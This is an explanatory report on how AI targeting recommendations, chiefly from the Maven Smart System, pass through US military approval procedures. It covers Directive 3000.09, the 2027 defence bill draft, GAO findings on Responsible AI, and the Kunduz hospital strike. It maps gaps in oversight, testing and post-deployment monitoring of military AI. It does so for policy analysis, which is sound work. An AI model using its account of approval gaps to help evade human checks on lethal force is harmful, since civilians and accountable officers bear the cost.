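# Human approval of AI recommendations in military operations: authority, access to data, and responsibility for outcomes

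## How an AI recommendation becomes a military action

An AI decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends an action to a person, who formally decides. Armed forces use these systems to spot vehicles in drone video, propose and rank targets, match weapons to those targets, and help with routine work such as supply. A recommendation here means any output that proposes an action, such as a named target, an order of priority or a place to send a casualty. Most of the public record on these systems is American or Israeli, and the procedures in this section are mainly American.

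*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces military decision-support software back to the 1970s, when it ran on intricate decision trees. These older programs follow fixed rules. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of calculating an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. The same figures always produce the same answer, and an officer could check it by hand. Newer systems learn statistical patterns from large amounts of data, and the path from input to output is often hard to follow, so the person who approves a recommendation usually cannot check it by repeating the calculation.

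Public debate has focused more on autonomous weapons than on decision-support systems. Once activated, autonomous weapons select targets and apply force to them without human intervention, whereas a decision-support system leaves the final decision to a person. People usually describe this as keeping a human in the loop, meaning that the action cannot happen until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the action goes ahead unless someone stops it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that decision-support systems have escaped scrutiny because people assume they preserve human judgment. They also argue that Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, does not cover these systems.

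Palantir, the American company behind the Pentagon's best-known targeting software, told the defence publisher Janes about trials in which a soldier approved targeting information on a phone or tablet and passed it on. Rozouvan's *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* also reports a company representative's account of a message that went straight to an aircraft's fire-control computer, so the pilot only had to confirm the engagement by releasing the missile. Without that confirmation, the arrangement would be an autonomous weapon or something very close to it.

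### From sensor to strike

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) describes the American targeting procedure. Commanders must follow this doctrine manual unless they judge that exceptional circumstances dictate otherwise. It divides targeting into six phases, which can overlap: the commander's guidance, target development, analysis of weapons and their effects, the commander's decision, the mission, and assessment. Suppose, for example, that a drone films trucks backing up to a warehouse one street away from a clinic.

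Before the drone takes off, the joint force commander, who is in charge of all the services in an operation, issues guidance on priorities and permitted actions. The commander also delegates authority in this guidance, specifying who else may validate a target and who may approve the target list. Approval authority, the power to give the consent an action requires, therefore exists before any software produces an output.

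The drone's video is then combined with satellite images, radar returns and intercepted communications. A computer-vision model labels the trucks and perhaps the building, and an analyst confirms or rejects each label. If the warehouse looks like a weapons store, staff open an electronic folder on it and, once the folder meets a set standard, add the warehouse to a list of candidate targets. Under the American definition, a target is only something "considered for possible engagement", so calling the warehouse a target does not mean that anyone has decided to attack it. NATO's *AJP-3.9* defines the term more broadly, to include any area, object or person against which a force can use a capability. The United States has formally reserved the right to keep its own definition in coalition operations, so allies looking at the same screen may mean slightly different things by "target".

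The next step is to check the intelligence through vetting, which doctrine distinguishes from validation. In vetting, intelligence agencies examine whether the target folder describes the object correctly. Vetting is optional. The commander requests it when the risk of a mistaken description is high or when a building may have both civilian and military uses. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn against vetting every target because that would strain the agencies' capacity. This approach works if commanders can tell which targets are doubtful. AI makes that harder because it can propose many more targets, and because commanders are unlikely to request vetting when a wrong label looks certain.

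Validation is the compulsory part. A board or similar body confirms that the target fits the commander's guidance, the law and the rules of engagement, then places it on one of two lists, depending on whether attacks on it are restricted. Staff must also consult the no-strike list, the register of protected places such as hospitals and schools. The clinic should be on that list, but this depends on somebody having entered it and kept the entry current. Out-of-date records are the most likely explanation so far for the US strike on a school at Minab, in Iran, in February 2026.

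Planners then choose a weapon and predict what else it would damage. Trained and certified staff produce this collateral damage estimate, which helps determine how senior the person approving the strike must be. If the expected harm exceeds the limits set for the theatre of operations, the decision goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President. Under doctrine, a number of predicted casualties cannot by itself authorise a strike or send the decision higher. A military lawyer, the staff judge advocate, advises throughout on the law and the rules of engagement, but the commander decides whether to consent.

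In the fourth phase, the staff brief the commander on a draft target list, normally in order of priority, and the commander accepts, rejects or changes it. One approval may therefore cover the warehouse and many other places. Orders then go to the units, and the crew must identify the object again before they release the weapon. Afterwards, analysts assess the physical damage, any harm to civilians and whether to attack again.

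If the trucks are about to leave, staff use a faster route than this deliberate one, usually within the current 24 hours. Its steps are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The same legal requirements apply, but the file on the target may contain less information. An aircraft that carries both the sensor and the weapon can complete most of these steps alone, with what doctrine calls a "much abbreviated coordination and approval process". AI that shortens each step has its greatest effect on this faster route, which already allowed the least time for checking.

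### What the Maven Smart System does

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to sort through drone footage that analysts had no time to watch. The Maven Smart System is the software platform that grew out of it, and Palantir is its main contractor. The version at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS. The platform shows data from these sources on a single map. Computer-vision models mark possible targets in live video with yellow boxes, and users can confirm or correct the labels. A second algorithm proposes aircraft or other units that could strike and ranks them by time, distance and fuel. The user can then order the strike and watch the result on the same screen.

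Language models came later. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that commanders can use them to list targets by type, rank them by strategic importance and, after an attack, turn damage reports into new target lists within minutes. These functions have relied on Anthropic's Claude, which Pentagon contractors must now remove after a 2026 contract dispute.

Militaries now use AI at the start of the process to sort data, label objects and propose targets, in the middle to pair targets with weapons, and at the end to assess the damage. On the public evidence, validation, legal advice and approval remain human steps. Software has sped up these steps the least, while every step before them is now faster.

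Evidence of how much faster AI makes this process comes mostly from official claims. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credits Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the 2026 war with Iran, or about 340 a day, one every four minutes. That rate doesn't show how long anyone spent reviewing each target, since many teams work in parallel and planners may have prepared some targets years before. *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, a Tom's Hardware article citing another outlet, attributes a bolder figure of 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour to the head of the Pentagon's mapping and imagery agency. CSIS notes that in army exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the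 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000.

All of these figures measure output. CSIS also says that Maven speeds up targeting without any loss of rigour or judgment, but the figures in its guide cannot support that claim because none of them counts errors. The hundredfold cut in staff saves labour, but it also leaves fewer people who might have noticed something odd about the warehouse. The one outside check on results, *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examined early use of the technology in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced harm to civilians. Harm rose as the AI was introduced. This does not prove that the AI was the cause, but it does put the burden of proof on those who promise that the technology will reduce harm.

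### Three approvals

When officials say that a military AI system is "approved", they may mean any of three things, and different people give each consent.

One is approval to field the system, which means buying it, connecting it and letting units use it. Senior defence officials and the heads of the services normally give this approval. In March 2026 Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a program of record, a permanent line in the defence budget. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that every combatant command was already using it. The Pentagon counted about 50,000 users in January and over 100,000 by September. In October the Marine Corps extended its licence from selected commands to the whole service. Approval to field a system can also carry local conditions. CSET, a research centre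 at Georgetown University, recommends that commanders set the time, place and context in which their units may use such software, and that operators involved in lethal operations pass an examination before using it. A licence that covers everyone in a service fits poorly with these proposals.

Another approval allows the system to use a body of data. It comes from the data custodian, which holds the records and decides who may use them. The custodian may be an intelligence agency for its intercepts, an ally for its own reports, or a hospital for its patient files. The Marine Corps licence shows how this approval differs from approval to use the software. It entitles personnel to Maven accounts only "within those domains they have authorized access", as quoted in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). A marine may therefore have the software but lack permission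 to see data that another marine can see through it. Data rules also govern where the computing happens. At the conference Harper covered, James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said the department cannot train a model on classified data in a commercial data centre.

The last step is approval to act on one particular output. For a strike, this approval comes from the joint force commander or an officer the commander has delegated it to, and from the Secretary or the President in the most sensitive cases. There is pressure to delegate this authority to lower levels of command. American doctrine already favours giving the power to engage urgent targets to whichever command post has the best information. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026), from the London defence institute RUSI, urges European forces to change how they delegate authority to work faster and at larger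 scale, while balancing speed with legal safeguards.

None of these consents implies another. In the invented case, the Pentagon has fielded the software and the drone unit has cleared its video for use, but nobody has agreed to bomb the warehouse. Similarly, full authority to strike the warehouse does not give a commander the right to search the clinic's patient records for wounded fighters. Much confusion about "human approval" arises when someone asks about one of these consents and is told about another.

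### What the approver must decide

Under the law of armed conflict, the person who approves an attack has three duties.

Distinction is the duty to tell military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only the former. When the Department of Defense revised its Law of War Manual in 2023, it recognised a legal duty to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. The commander must therefore start by presuming that the warehouse is protected. The law is less clear about how much doubt the commander may have when ordering an attack. According to a commentary in Lawfare, nobody thinks that the slightest doubt forbids an attack, but some doubts are serious enough to rule out a decision in good faith. The law sets no percentage, so the confidence score beside the yellow box cannot settle whether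 the doubt is low enough to attack, however precise the score looks.

Precautions are the steps an attacker can feasibly take to verify the target and spare civilians, such as making another drone pass, using a smaller bomb, or striking at night when the street outside a clinic is empty. The Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, a legal commentary published at West Point, interprets international law as requiring the decision-maker to consider all relevant and reasonably available information. Data fusion may raise that standard. If one of 179 feeds shows patients queuing outside the clinic, and the approver could have opened it with a click, it becomes difficult to argue that the information was not reasonably available.

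Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete military advantage anticipated. The collateral damage estimate covers only the civilian harm. Somebody also has to judge the military value of destroying the warehouse, and software that ranks targets by importance provides an implicit estimate of that value, which a hurried commander could adopt without noticing. These duties begin before the final approval. The Field Artillery Association's *King of Battle, Your counsel is calling* ties distinction to the early steps of the Army's targeting method, when soldiers select the target and then examine the area around it for civilians, and AI is now used in those steps.

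Suppose the strike goes ahead and hits the clinic. A person is responsible if they had a duty in the matter or deserve blame for how it went, and accountable if they have to explain what happened and face consequences. Often the same person is both. But an analyst who accepted the label on the warehouse without looking may well be responsible and never have to answer to anyone, and the commander may have to answer to an inquiry even after doing everything the law requires. Under doctrine, when intelligence agencies vet a target, their answers clarify the commander's risk but do not "reduce or share in" it. It would be strange if a software label shared that risk when an agency's considered opinion does not.

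Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to name one person in the chain of command as accountable for each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force. They also ask for logs and readable records of the system's reasoning. A named officer can explain very little without a record of what the system proposed, who confirmed the label and what else was on the screen.

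## What Pentagon policy and the 2027 defence bill say about who approves

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), names the officials who must agree before the department develops or fields an autonomous weapon. It doesn't specify who must approve a particular strike, which remains the commander's decision.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive covers both autonomous weapon systems and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. It applies from design to use in combat, and to both lethal and non-lethal force.

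The directive's rules do not apply to cyber tools, unarmed platforms, mines, unguided munitions, munitions steered by hand, or systems that are not weapons. Michael Horowitz, then director of the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office, told DefenseScoop (2023) that other policies already governed cyber systems. An attacker can close a hospital by disabling its network, so the directive leaves out one way an AI recommendation could harm patients. The directive also has no separate rule for hospitals. Their protection comes from the law of armed conflict and the no-strike list.

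A Pentagon directive requires three officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and three to approve it before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it at both stages. The third approval comes from the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and from the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding. At each stage, any one of the three can stop the weapon by withholding approval.

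Before development, the reviewers mostly check designs and plans, asking whether the design lets commanders exercise judgment, whether the weapon will stay within the time and area its operators intend, and whether it accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Lawyers must also have completed a preliminary review. Before fielding, the services must give the reviewers evidence that the interface, training and doctrine work, that the weapon has been tested under realistic conditions, and that monitoring is in place for changes in its data and surroundings. The weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, mission or intended targets change substantially.

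Four kinds of weapon skip this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attack, provided an operator supervises them and they engage only equipment, not people;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against equipment;
- autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment.

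In cases of urgent military need, any official involved in the reviews can also ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the whole requirement.

It is hard to tell how often anyone has used this procedure. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 Congressional Research Service finding that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review under the 2012 directive. When campaigners asked about this in January 2023, a Pentagon official declined to discuss individual weapons. The review may have deterred some proposals before they reached the three officials, or there may have been no proposals that needed it. Scharre (2023), in *NOTEWORTHY*, describes the 2023 text as the first major update since 2012, when he led the group that drafted the original. Breaking Defense (2023) reports that the update made the review easier to follow, with a flowchart and an advisory working group, but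 added no major limits on developing autonomous weapons.

The underlying standard is that a weapon's design must leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" by the people who command and operate it. The directive's three-page glossary does not define this phrase, though it defines terms as minor as "operating state". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) also notes the lack of a clear definition.

 

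The phrase therefore takes its meaning from the duties that accompany it. Trained operators must be able to understand the interface, see which actions the weapon will take and which are left to them, and switch its functions on and off. Relevant personnel must be able to audit and explain the technology and its data sources. The services must certify that operators have the training to exercise judgment. If a weapon cannot finish an attack within the intended time and area, it must break off or request more operator input.

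None of these duties requires a person to approve each attack, although some people cite the standard as a promise that one will. A commander can exercise the required judgment when deciding where and when to switch on an autonomous weapon, which may then choose its own targets. The standard therefore allows a human in the loop, a human on the loop, or nobody intervening after activation.

### Does the directive reach software that only recommends?

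Rosen and Anderson-Samways think the directive does not cover software that only makes recommendations, and its text supports them well. It excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". Software that labels a warehouse and suggests an aircraft to bomb it carries no explosive and releases nothing. On this reading, the directive covers the bomb and the aircraft but not the program that picked the warehouse.

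The glossary supports a wider reading. Its definition of semi-autonomous weapon systems includes those that use autonomy to identify potential targets, cue them to operators or prioritise selected targets, as long as the operator keeps control over which targets to engage. This comes close to describing the Maven Smart System. The case for the wider reading is stronger where the software connects directly to a weapon, as in the Palantir account of a message that went straight to an aircraft's fire-control computer, than where an analyst reads a recommendation on one system and a planner types it into another.

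The narrow reading fits the wording better for a stand-alone platform, because the glossary lists functions of weapon systems, and a program with those functions is not necessarily a weapon system. The three senior officials do not have to sign under either reading, because even if Maven counts as part of a semi-autonomous weapon, such weapons are exempt from the senior review.

The wider reading would add the second layer of duties: realistic testing, a legal review, an interface that operators understand, data sources that staff can audit, and certified training. Someone would also have to record in writing why the system needed no senior approval. For a person reviewing a warehouse that the system has marked, these duties matter more than approval by three senior officials in Washington, because they determine what that person can find out before agreeing.

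The word "select" also causes difficulty. The Department of Defense defines target selection as identifying an individual target or specific group of targets for engagement. If software proposes the warehouse and an officer accepts within seconds, the officer has formally selected it, though the software did the identifying. The directive sets no minimum time and no list of things the officer must have looked at to distinguish selecting a target from merely agreeing to one. However, a general class of targets, such as a model of tank, does not count as a specific target group under the directive, so an operator who told a weapon to attack every tank of that model would be using an autonomous weapon.

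The directive's idea of failure also suits weapons better than recommendations. Its main aim is to reduce "unintended engagements", meaning force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. If software labels a clinic as a weapons store, and an officer believes it and bombs the building, the strike could count as unintended because nobody meant to hit a clinic, or as intended because the officer meant to hit that building. Decision-support software typically causes harm when a person accepts a wrong recommendation, and the definition leaves it unclear whether such cases are unintended engagements.

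### The Senate committee's text

Congress could settle some of this in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets policy for the Pentagon. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft for fiscal 2027 on 10 June 2026. The Arms Control Association reports that the draft's AI provisions largely follow a bill that two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, had introduced two days earlier. The Republican majority accepted the provisions into the base text. The draft regulates the Pentagon's use of AI but also directs it to "maximize uses" of the technology.

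The draft keeps the standard of appropriate human judgment and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". It also lists requirements for the systems.

Operators must be able to supervise the system, intervene or terminate its operation, and take manual control through a fail-safe. They must also have enough monitoring data to know what it is doing. These clauses are useful for a weapon that acts by itself, but they add little for software that only recommends. Nothing happens until a person acts on the recommendation, and being able to stop the system does not help an officer who sees no reason to stop.

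The system must keep records of its target-selection data and logic. This clause would matter most here because, after a strike on the clinic, investigators could see which images the software had used, what it proposed and on what basis, and compare this with what the officer did. How much they would learn depends on what counts as "logic". A rule-based program can list the rules it applied, but a model that has learned statistical patterns may leave only a score and a list of inputs, which show more about the data it used than about why it produced that score.

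Systems must also comply with international law, the rules of engagement and Pentagon policy. This requirement adds few new obligations, since all three already bind the people involved.

The draft would write the directive's senior review into law, along with criteria for testing. Changing the review requirement would then take a vote in Congress, not just a Pentagon revision of the directive. The director of operational test and evaluation would check that systems work as expected against an enemy who adapts. The Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

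An incident repository would collect system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses would be the most valuable entries because if an analyst notices in time that the software has labelled a clinic as a weapons store, no one dies and there is normally no inquiry. A record of such catches would give the Pentagon a count of errors, which official figures on Maven lack. It would work only if units reported their catches and if a wrong label that a person corrected counted as an incident.

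The last clause forbids the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It is the draft's only absolute prohibition on a type of decision. The clause still allows AI to help choose nuclear targets, a use that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed to ban in a separate bill on 2 June. The committee's language on domestic surveillance is less specific than rival Democratic proposals.

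The sections deal with military AI as well as autonomous weapons, so they seem to apply more broadly than the directive. The final law's definition of the systems it covers will determine whether software that only makes recommendations must meet the requirements.

The House and Senate must still agree on a single text before the 2027 defence bill can become law. In mid-November 2026, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) listed that negotiation among Congress's remaining tasks. Senator Tim Kaine, in Defense Daily's *Kaine*, predicted that Congress would settle the policy bill and defence spending at the same time. That would tie the AI clauses to an unrelated dispute over money. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urges negotiators to include strong AI safeguards in the final bill.

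The elections of 3 November may matter more than the lobbying. Democrats won both chambers and take over the committees on 3 January 2027. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), Reed is in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee. If this Congress fails to pass the bill, it lapses, and Reed, one of the two senators whose proposal the committee largely followed, would probably lead the next attempt.

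### The January 2026 strategy and the GAO review

The Pentagon was trying to remove delays while the Senate committee was drafting limits. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that called for an "AI first" fighting force. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, summarises the strategy in *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026. The strategy set new timelines for development and required the department to measure what new AI tools contribute to missions.

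The strategy also changed what the Pentagon means by "Responsible AI", its name since 2021 for putting its AI ethics principles into practice. According to GAO, Responsible AI now means using models free from usage policies that may limit lawful military applications. The term had mainly described the department's duties to check its systems, and it now also covers freedom from suppliers' restrictions. In a speech that month, quoted in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, Hegseth argued that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the impacts of imperfect alignment".

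GAO examined how well the Pentagon was meeting its older commitments. The Pentagon reported 378 AI use cases in February 2026. GAO surveyed 10 parts of the department about 10 selected projects, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. An NPR report carried by KJZZ describes the respondents as 10 officials. The projects included tools to identify targets automatically, process surveillance and improve tactical decisions.

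Most of the 10 respondents reported taking at least initial steps towards the department's six tenets of Responsible AI, which include oversight and monitoring. Six had identified risks in using their projects in operations. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

These numbers call for caution because the ten projects are fewer than 3 per cent of the total, GAO selected them, some were at an early stage, and the answers came from people involved in building them. The six teams that identified risks may have been the most careful, since a team that finds no risk in a targeting tool has probably not looked hard. The three that did not know about monitoring are more worrying, because models can get worse as the places and objects in their data change, and an officer who approves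 a recommendation cannot notice this from a single output.

GAO's department-wide findings do not depend on the small sample. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for Responsible AI remained incomplete in April 2026. The division in charge of the work had filled three of its 10 posts by February, and officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. A council meant to solve shared problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that more collaboration could have eased difficulties they had during that period.

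The Pentagon agreed to give the council a charter and to address the staffing, but GAO told NPR that the Pentagon had done neither by 22 October. Part of the problem is that the tenets come from a memo and not from a department instruction, as Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out. A project team may therefore be able to ignore them without breaking a binding rule.

### Where the software-buying rules put human oversight

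If targeting software is not a weapon, the directive's tests do not apply to it, and a requirement for a proper human check would most likely come from the rules for buying software. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) examines those rules. The Pentagon buys software mainly through its Software Acquisition Pathway. In the planning phase, the team writes its strategies for testing, security and support. It then builds and delivers the software in rapid cycles.

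Lugo and Davis traced two hypothetical projects, one for AI and one for conventional software, through the planning phase. At each point where the project team would have to write a document or make a decision, Lugo and Davis looked for guidance on issues that distinguish AI from conventional software and rated it explicit, partial or absent. The pathway's guidance covered modular development and general cybersecurity well, but it was weaker or absent on training data, tracing a model's history, when to retrain a model and what to do when its performance drifts.

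Lugo and Davis found that guidance on human oversight is scattered across supplementary documents and not built into the steps that every team must complete. Some of these documents are mandatory and others only advisory, so each office has to work out which apply. Two offices buying similar targeting tools could reach different answers about what the approver must see, and both could believe they had followed the rules. The study used an invented project, so it cannot show what real offices do, and a conscientious team might well find the right documents. But it shows that the procedure does not lead teams to them, and one of the places they would go for help is the thinly staffed division that GAO examined.

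### British, European and international rules

British policy and the international declaration that Washington promoted both have a broader scope. The UK Ministry of Defence's 2024 policy on dependable AI, JSP 936, applies to AI across defence and not only to weapons, so it covers AI programs that only recommend targets. It also requires the main parts of the ministry to have senior officers responsible for AI.

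The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, also covers military AI in general. States that endorse it agree to train the people who use or approve AI systems, partly to reduce automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The declaration addresses this bias more directly than Directive 3000.09 does, but it is not legally binding, and it leaves each state to decide who approves what.

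The European Union's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It still covers systems sold for both military and civilian use, so a triage tool for army medics and civilian emergency wards could fall under the Act, while a targeting tool would not.

### Is the existing standard enough?

The best argument for leaving the standard alone is that no fixed rule could suit every weapon. A ship's crew facing a dozen incoming missiles has no time to deliberate over each one, while a planner choosing a building to bomb next week does. The word "appropriate" allows for both. The directive's exemptions apply this idea sensibly, since they depend on how urgent the attack is and whether the weapon engages equipment or people. Defenders of the standard can add that commanders remain bound by the law of armed conflict, and that software that only makes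 recommendations does not change the targeting procedure, which still includes validation, legal advice and a human decision.

Human Rights Watch considers the 2023 directive an inadequate response to the legal and ethical risks of autonomous weapons. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, is less critical and favours updating the definitions. For decision-support software, though, the flexible wording is a smaller problem than the fact that nobody has to apply it. The three senior officials do not review these systems, the question does not reliably come up during procurement, and most posts in the office that should help are empty. The defence that a human decides anyway holds only if that person has the time, training and information to decide well, which a review would have to establish.

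Owen Daniels of CSET told Military Times that exercising appropriate judgment over a military AI system requires a thorough understanding of its operating boundaries, gained through development, testing and training. The directive already requires that work for semi-autonomous weapons. The Pentagon could extend the same duties to any software that proposes targets without adding senior approvals or slowing a ship's defences.

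Hegseth would object that even this takes time. The Pentagon argued in 2022 that it would save time, because troops adopt systems sooner when they have reason to trust them. Neither side has published figures that settle the matter. But testing mostly causes delay before a system enters service, while a bad recommendation can harm the people in the building.

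## Who approved the hospital strikes at Kunduz and Khan Younis

The law protects a hospital more strongly than the warehouse in the earlier example, so attacking a hospital requires more findings and usually a more senior approver. Those safeguards failed when American forces attacked a trauma centre in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015. By the Israeli army's own first account, they also failed when it attacked Nasser Hospital in Khan Younis, Gaza, in August 2025. Neither strike is known to have followed an AI recommendation. The Kunduz strike came two years before Project Maven began. *A year after Israeli strikes killed journalists at a hospital* (2026), the Associated Press's account of the approvals at Nasser, published in the Los Angeles Times, names no AI system, though that doesn't rule out some use of software. Both cases are relevant because an AI recommendation to strike a hospital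 would need the same approvals.

### When a hospital loses protection

The main rules are in the Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949, which binds both the United States and Israel. Article 18 forbids attacks on civilian hospitals. Under Article 19, a hospital keeps its protection unless someone uses it to commit "acts harmful to the enemy" outside its humanitarian duties. The International Committee of the Red Cross's examples include launching attacks from the building, storing weapons in it and sheltering able-bodied fighters. Using the roof as a military observation post would also count.

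Several things that look military from a drone are not harmful acts. A hospital may treat wounded soldiers and hold rifles taken from them that staff have not yet handed in. Article 13 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that neither the United States nor Israel has ratified, also allows medical staff to carry light weapons to defend themselves and their patients, and armed guards to protect the building. Both countries accept many of the Protocol's rules as customary law, though not always in its wording. Armed men at the entrance may therefore be fighters who have taken over the hospital, or only its guards.

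Article 12 of the Protocol invites the warring parties to tell each other where their hospitals are, but a hospital that nobody has reported is still protected. Likewise, a hospital's absence from a no-strike list makes a mistaken attack more likely but does not make it lawful.

Even a genuine harmful act does not end a hospital's protection at once. The attacker must first give a warning and, "in all appropriate cases", set a reasonable time limit. The quoted phrase qualifies only the time limit. Protection ends only if the warning goes unheeded. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual makes an exception for self-defence, so troops under heavy fire from a hospital may shoot back immediately. That exception fits soldiers under fire much better than planners who have watched a suspected headquarters for weeks.

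If a hospital loses its protection, Article 57 of the Protocol still requires the usual precautions, and the attacker must call off the attack if the target turns out to be protected. Article 57 also requires advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. This warning lets people leave before an attack, whereas the warning in Article 19 gives the hospital a chance to end the misuse and avoid the attack. Proportionality also still applies, because patients and surgeons do not become targets when a commander uses the building.

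The Kunduz strike took place in a war between a government and insurgents, so different treaty articles apply. They protect medical units in much the same way and also require a warning.

### American approvals for protected sites

The Joint Chiefs of Staff set out the American procedure in an instruction dated 13 February 2009, *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology*. They issued a revised edition, 3160.01C, on 11 December 2015, ten weeks after the Kunduz strike. The revised edition is classified, according to Defense Daily, so outsiders cannot check exactly who must now approve an attack on a hospital.

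The 2009 instruction divides protected sites into two categories and places hospitals in the more sensitive one. Before attacking a listed hospital, the command must establish that the hospital has lost its protection and get approval at the level the command's orders require. The collateral damage estimate is separate and mostly concerns protected buildings near a target.

The collateral damage estimate has up to five levels. Staff begin by confirming that they have identified the target and checking for protected buildings within range of the weapon's effects. At the middle levels, they look for a weapon, fuse or angle of attack that would spare those buildings. If people would probably still die, staff forecast how many at the fifth level, based on who is likely to be nearby at that time of day. The Joint Staff briefing *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology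 (CDM)* lists a separate instruction on "Sensitive Target Approval and Review", the process for sending the most serious cases to Washington.

Commanders also used to have a casualty cut-off, a number of expected civilian deaths above which they could not approve a strike themselves, but the Pentagon dropped it from doctrine in 2018. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch told Defense Daily that without one, nothing forces commanders to discuss how much civilian harm is acceptable. Her concern is reasonable, but planners can also treat a cut-off as an allowance. If the limit is ten deaths, they have less reason to look for a way to cause fewer.

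The estimate forecasts the effects of hitting the building that the staff selected, so it does not apply if the crew fires at a different building.

### Kunduz: the commander approved a different building

Taliban fighters captured much of Kunduz in late September 2015. Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders) ran a trauma centre there and had given its coordinates to American and Afghan officials, most recently on 29 September. The centre was on the American no-strike list. In the early hours of 3 October, an AC-130 gunship, a cargo plane converted to carry heavy guns, fired on the centre for about half an hour. The attack killed 42 people, including 14 MSF staff, according to Doctors Without Borders (2016).

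Major General William Hickman completed the military's inquiry on 11 November 2015, and the Pentagon released a redacted version the following April as U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016). It describes failures that began before take-off. The gunship left more than an hour early to help troops who were reportedly under attack, so the crew missed the usual briefing and flew without the no-strike data. A communications failure then prevented the aircraft from sending video or receiving electronic messages, so the crew could not receive the data in flight either.

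The crew then believed that someone had fired a missile at them and moved to a more distant orbit, where their targeting equipment was less accurate. The intended target was an Afghan intelligence building that the Taliban had seized. When the crew entered its coordinates, the sensors pointed at an open field. The crew looked for a large building nearby that matched the description from Afghan forces on the ground, and chose the hospital. After the aircraft moved closer again, the same coordinates pointed the sensors at the correct building, but the crew kept the hospital as their target.

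The American ground force commander, a Special Forces officer, authorised the attack. He could not see the hospital or the intended target, an insurgent-held site about 400 metres away. *'Fog of War' Led to Deadly Kunduz Hospital Strike* (2016), on Military.com, quotes the finding that he and the crew believed the aircraft was firing at the insurgent-held site. His team had been fighting for five days, and the investigators listed fatigue among the causes.

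About a minute before firing, the gunship crew sent the coordinates of the building they were aiming at to their headquarters at Bagram air base. Staff there had the no-strike list but did not notice that the coordinates matched a hospital on it. MSF telephoned American officers about 12 minutes into the attack, but it took another 17 minutes for the headquarters and the special operations commander to understand the mistake, and by then the gunship had stopped firing.

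MSF had therefore reported the hospital's location as required, and the military had recorded it. Nobody compared the list with the target's coordinates in time to save the hospital. Simple software can make that comparison quickly and well, so a working data link and an automatic alarm might have prevented the strike. The commander's mistake would have been harder to prevent with software, because he approved a description and could not check which building the crew had matched to it. An officer who approves a labelled box on a screen may also be unable to check whether the label is correct.

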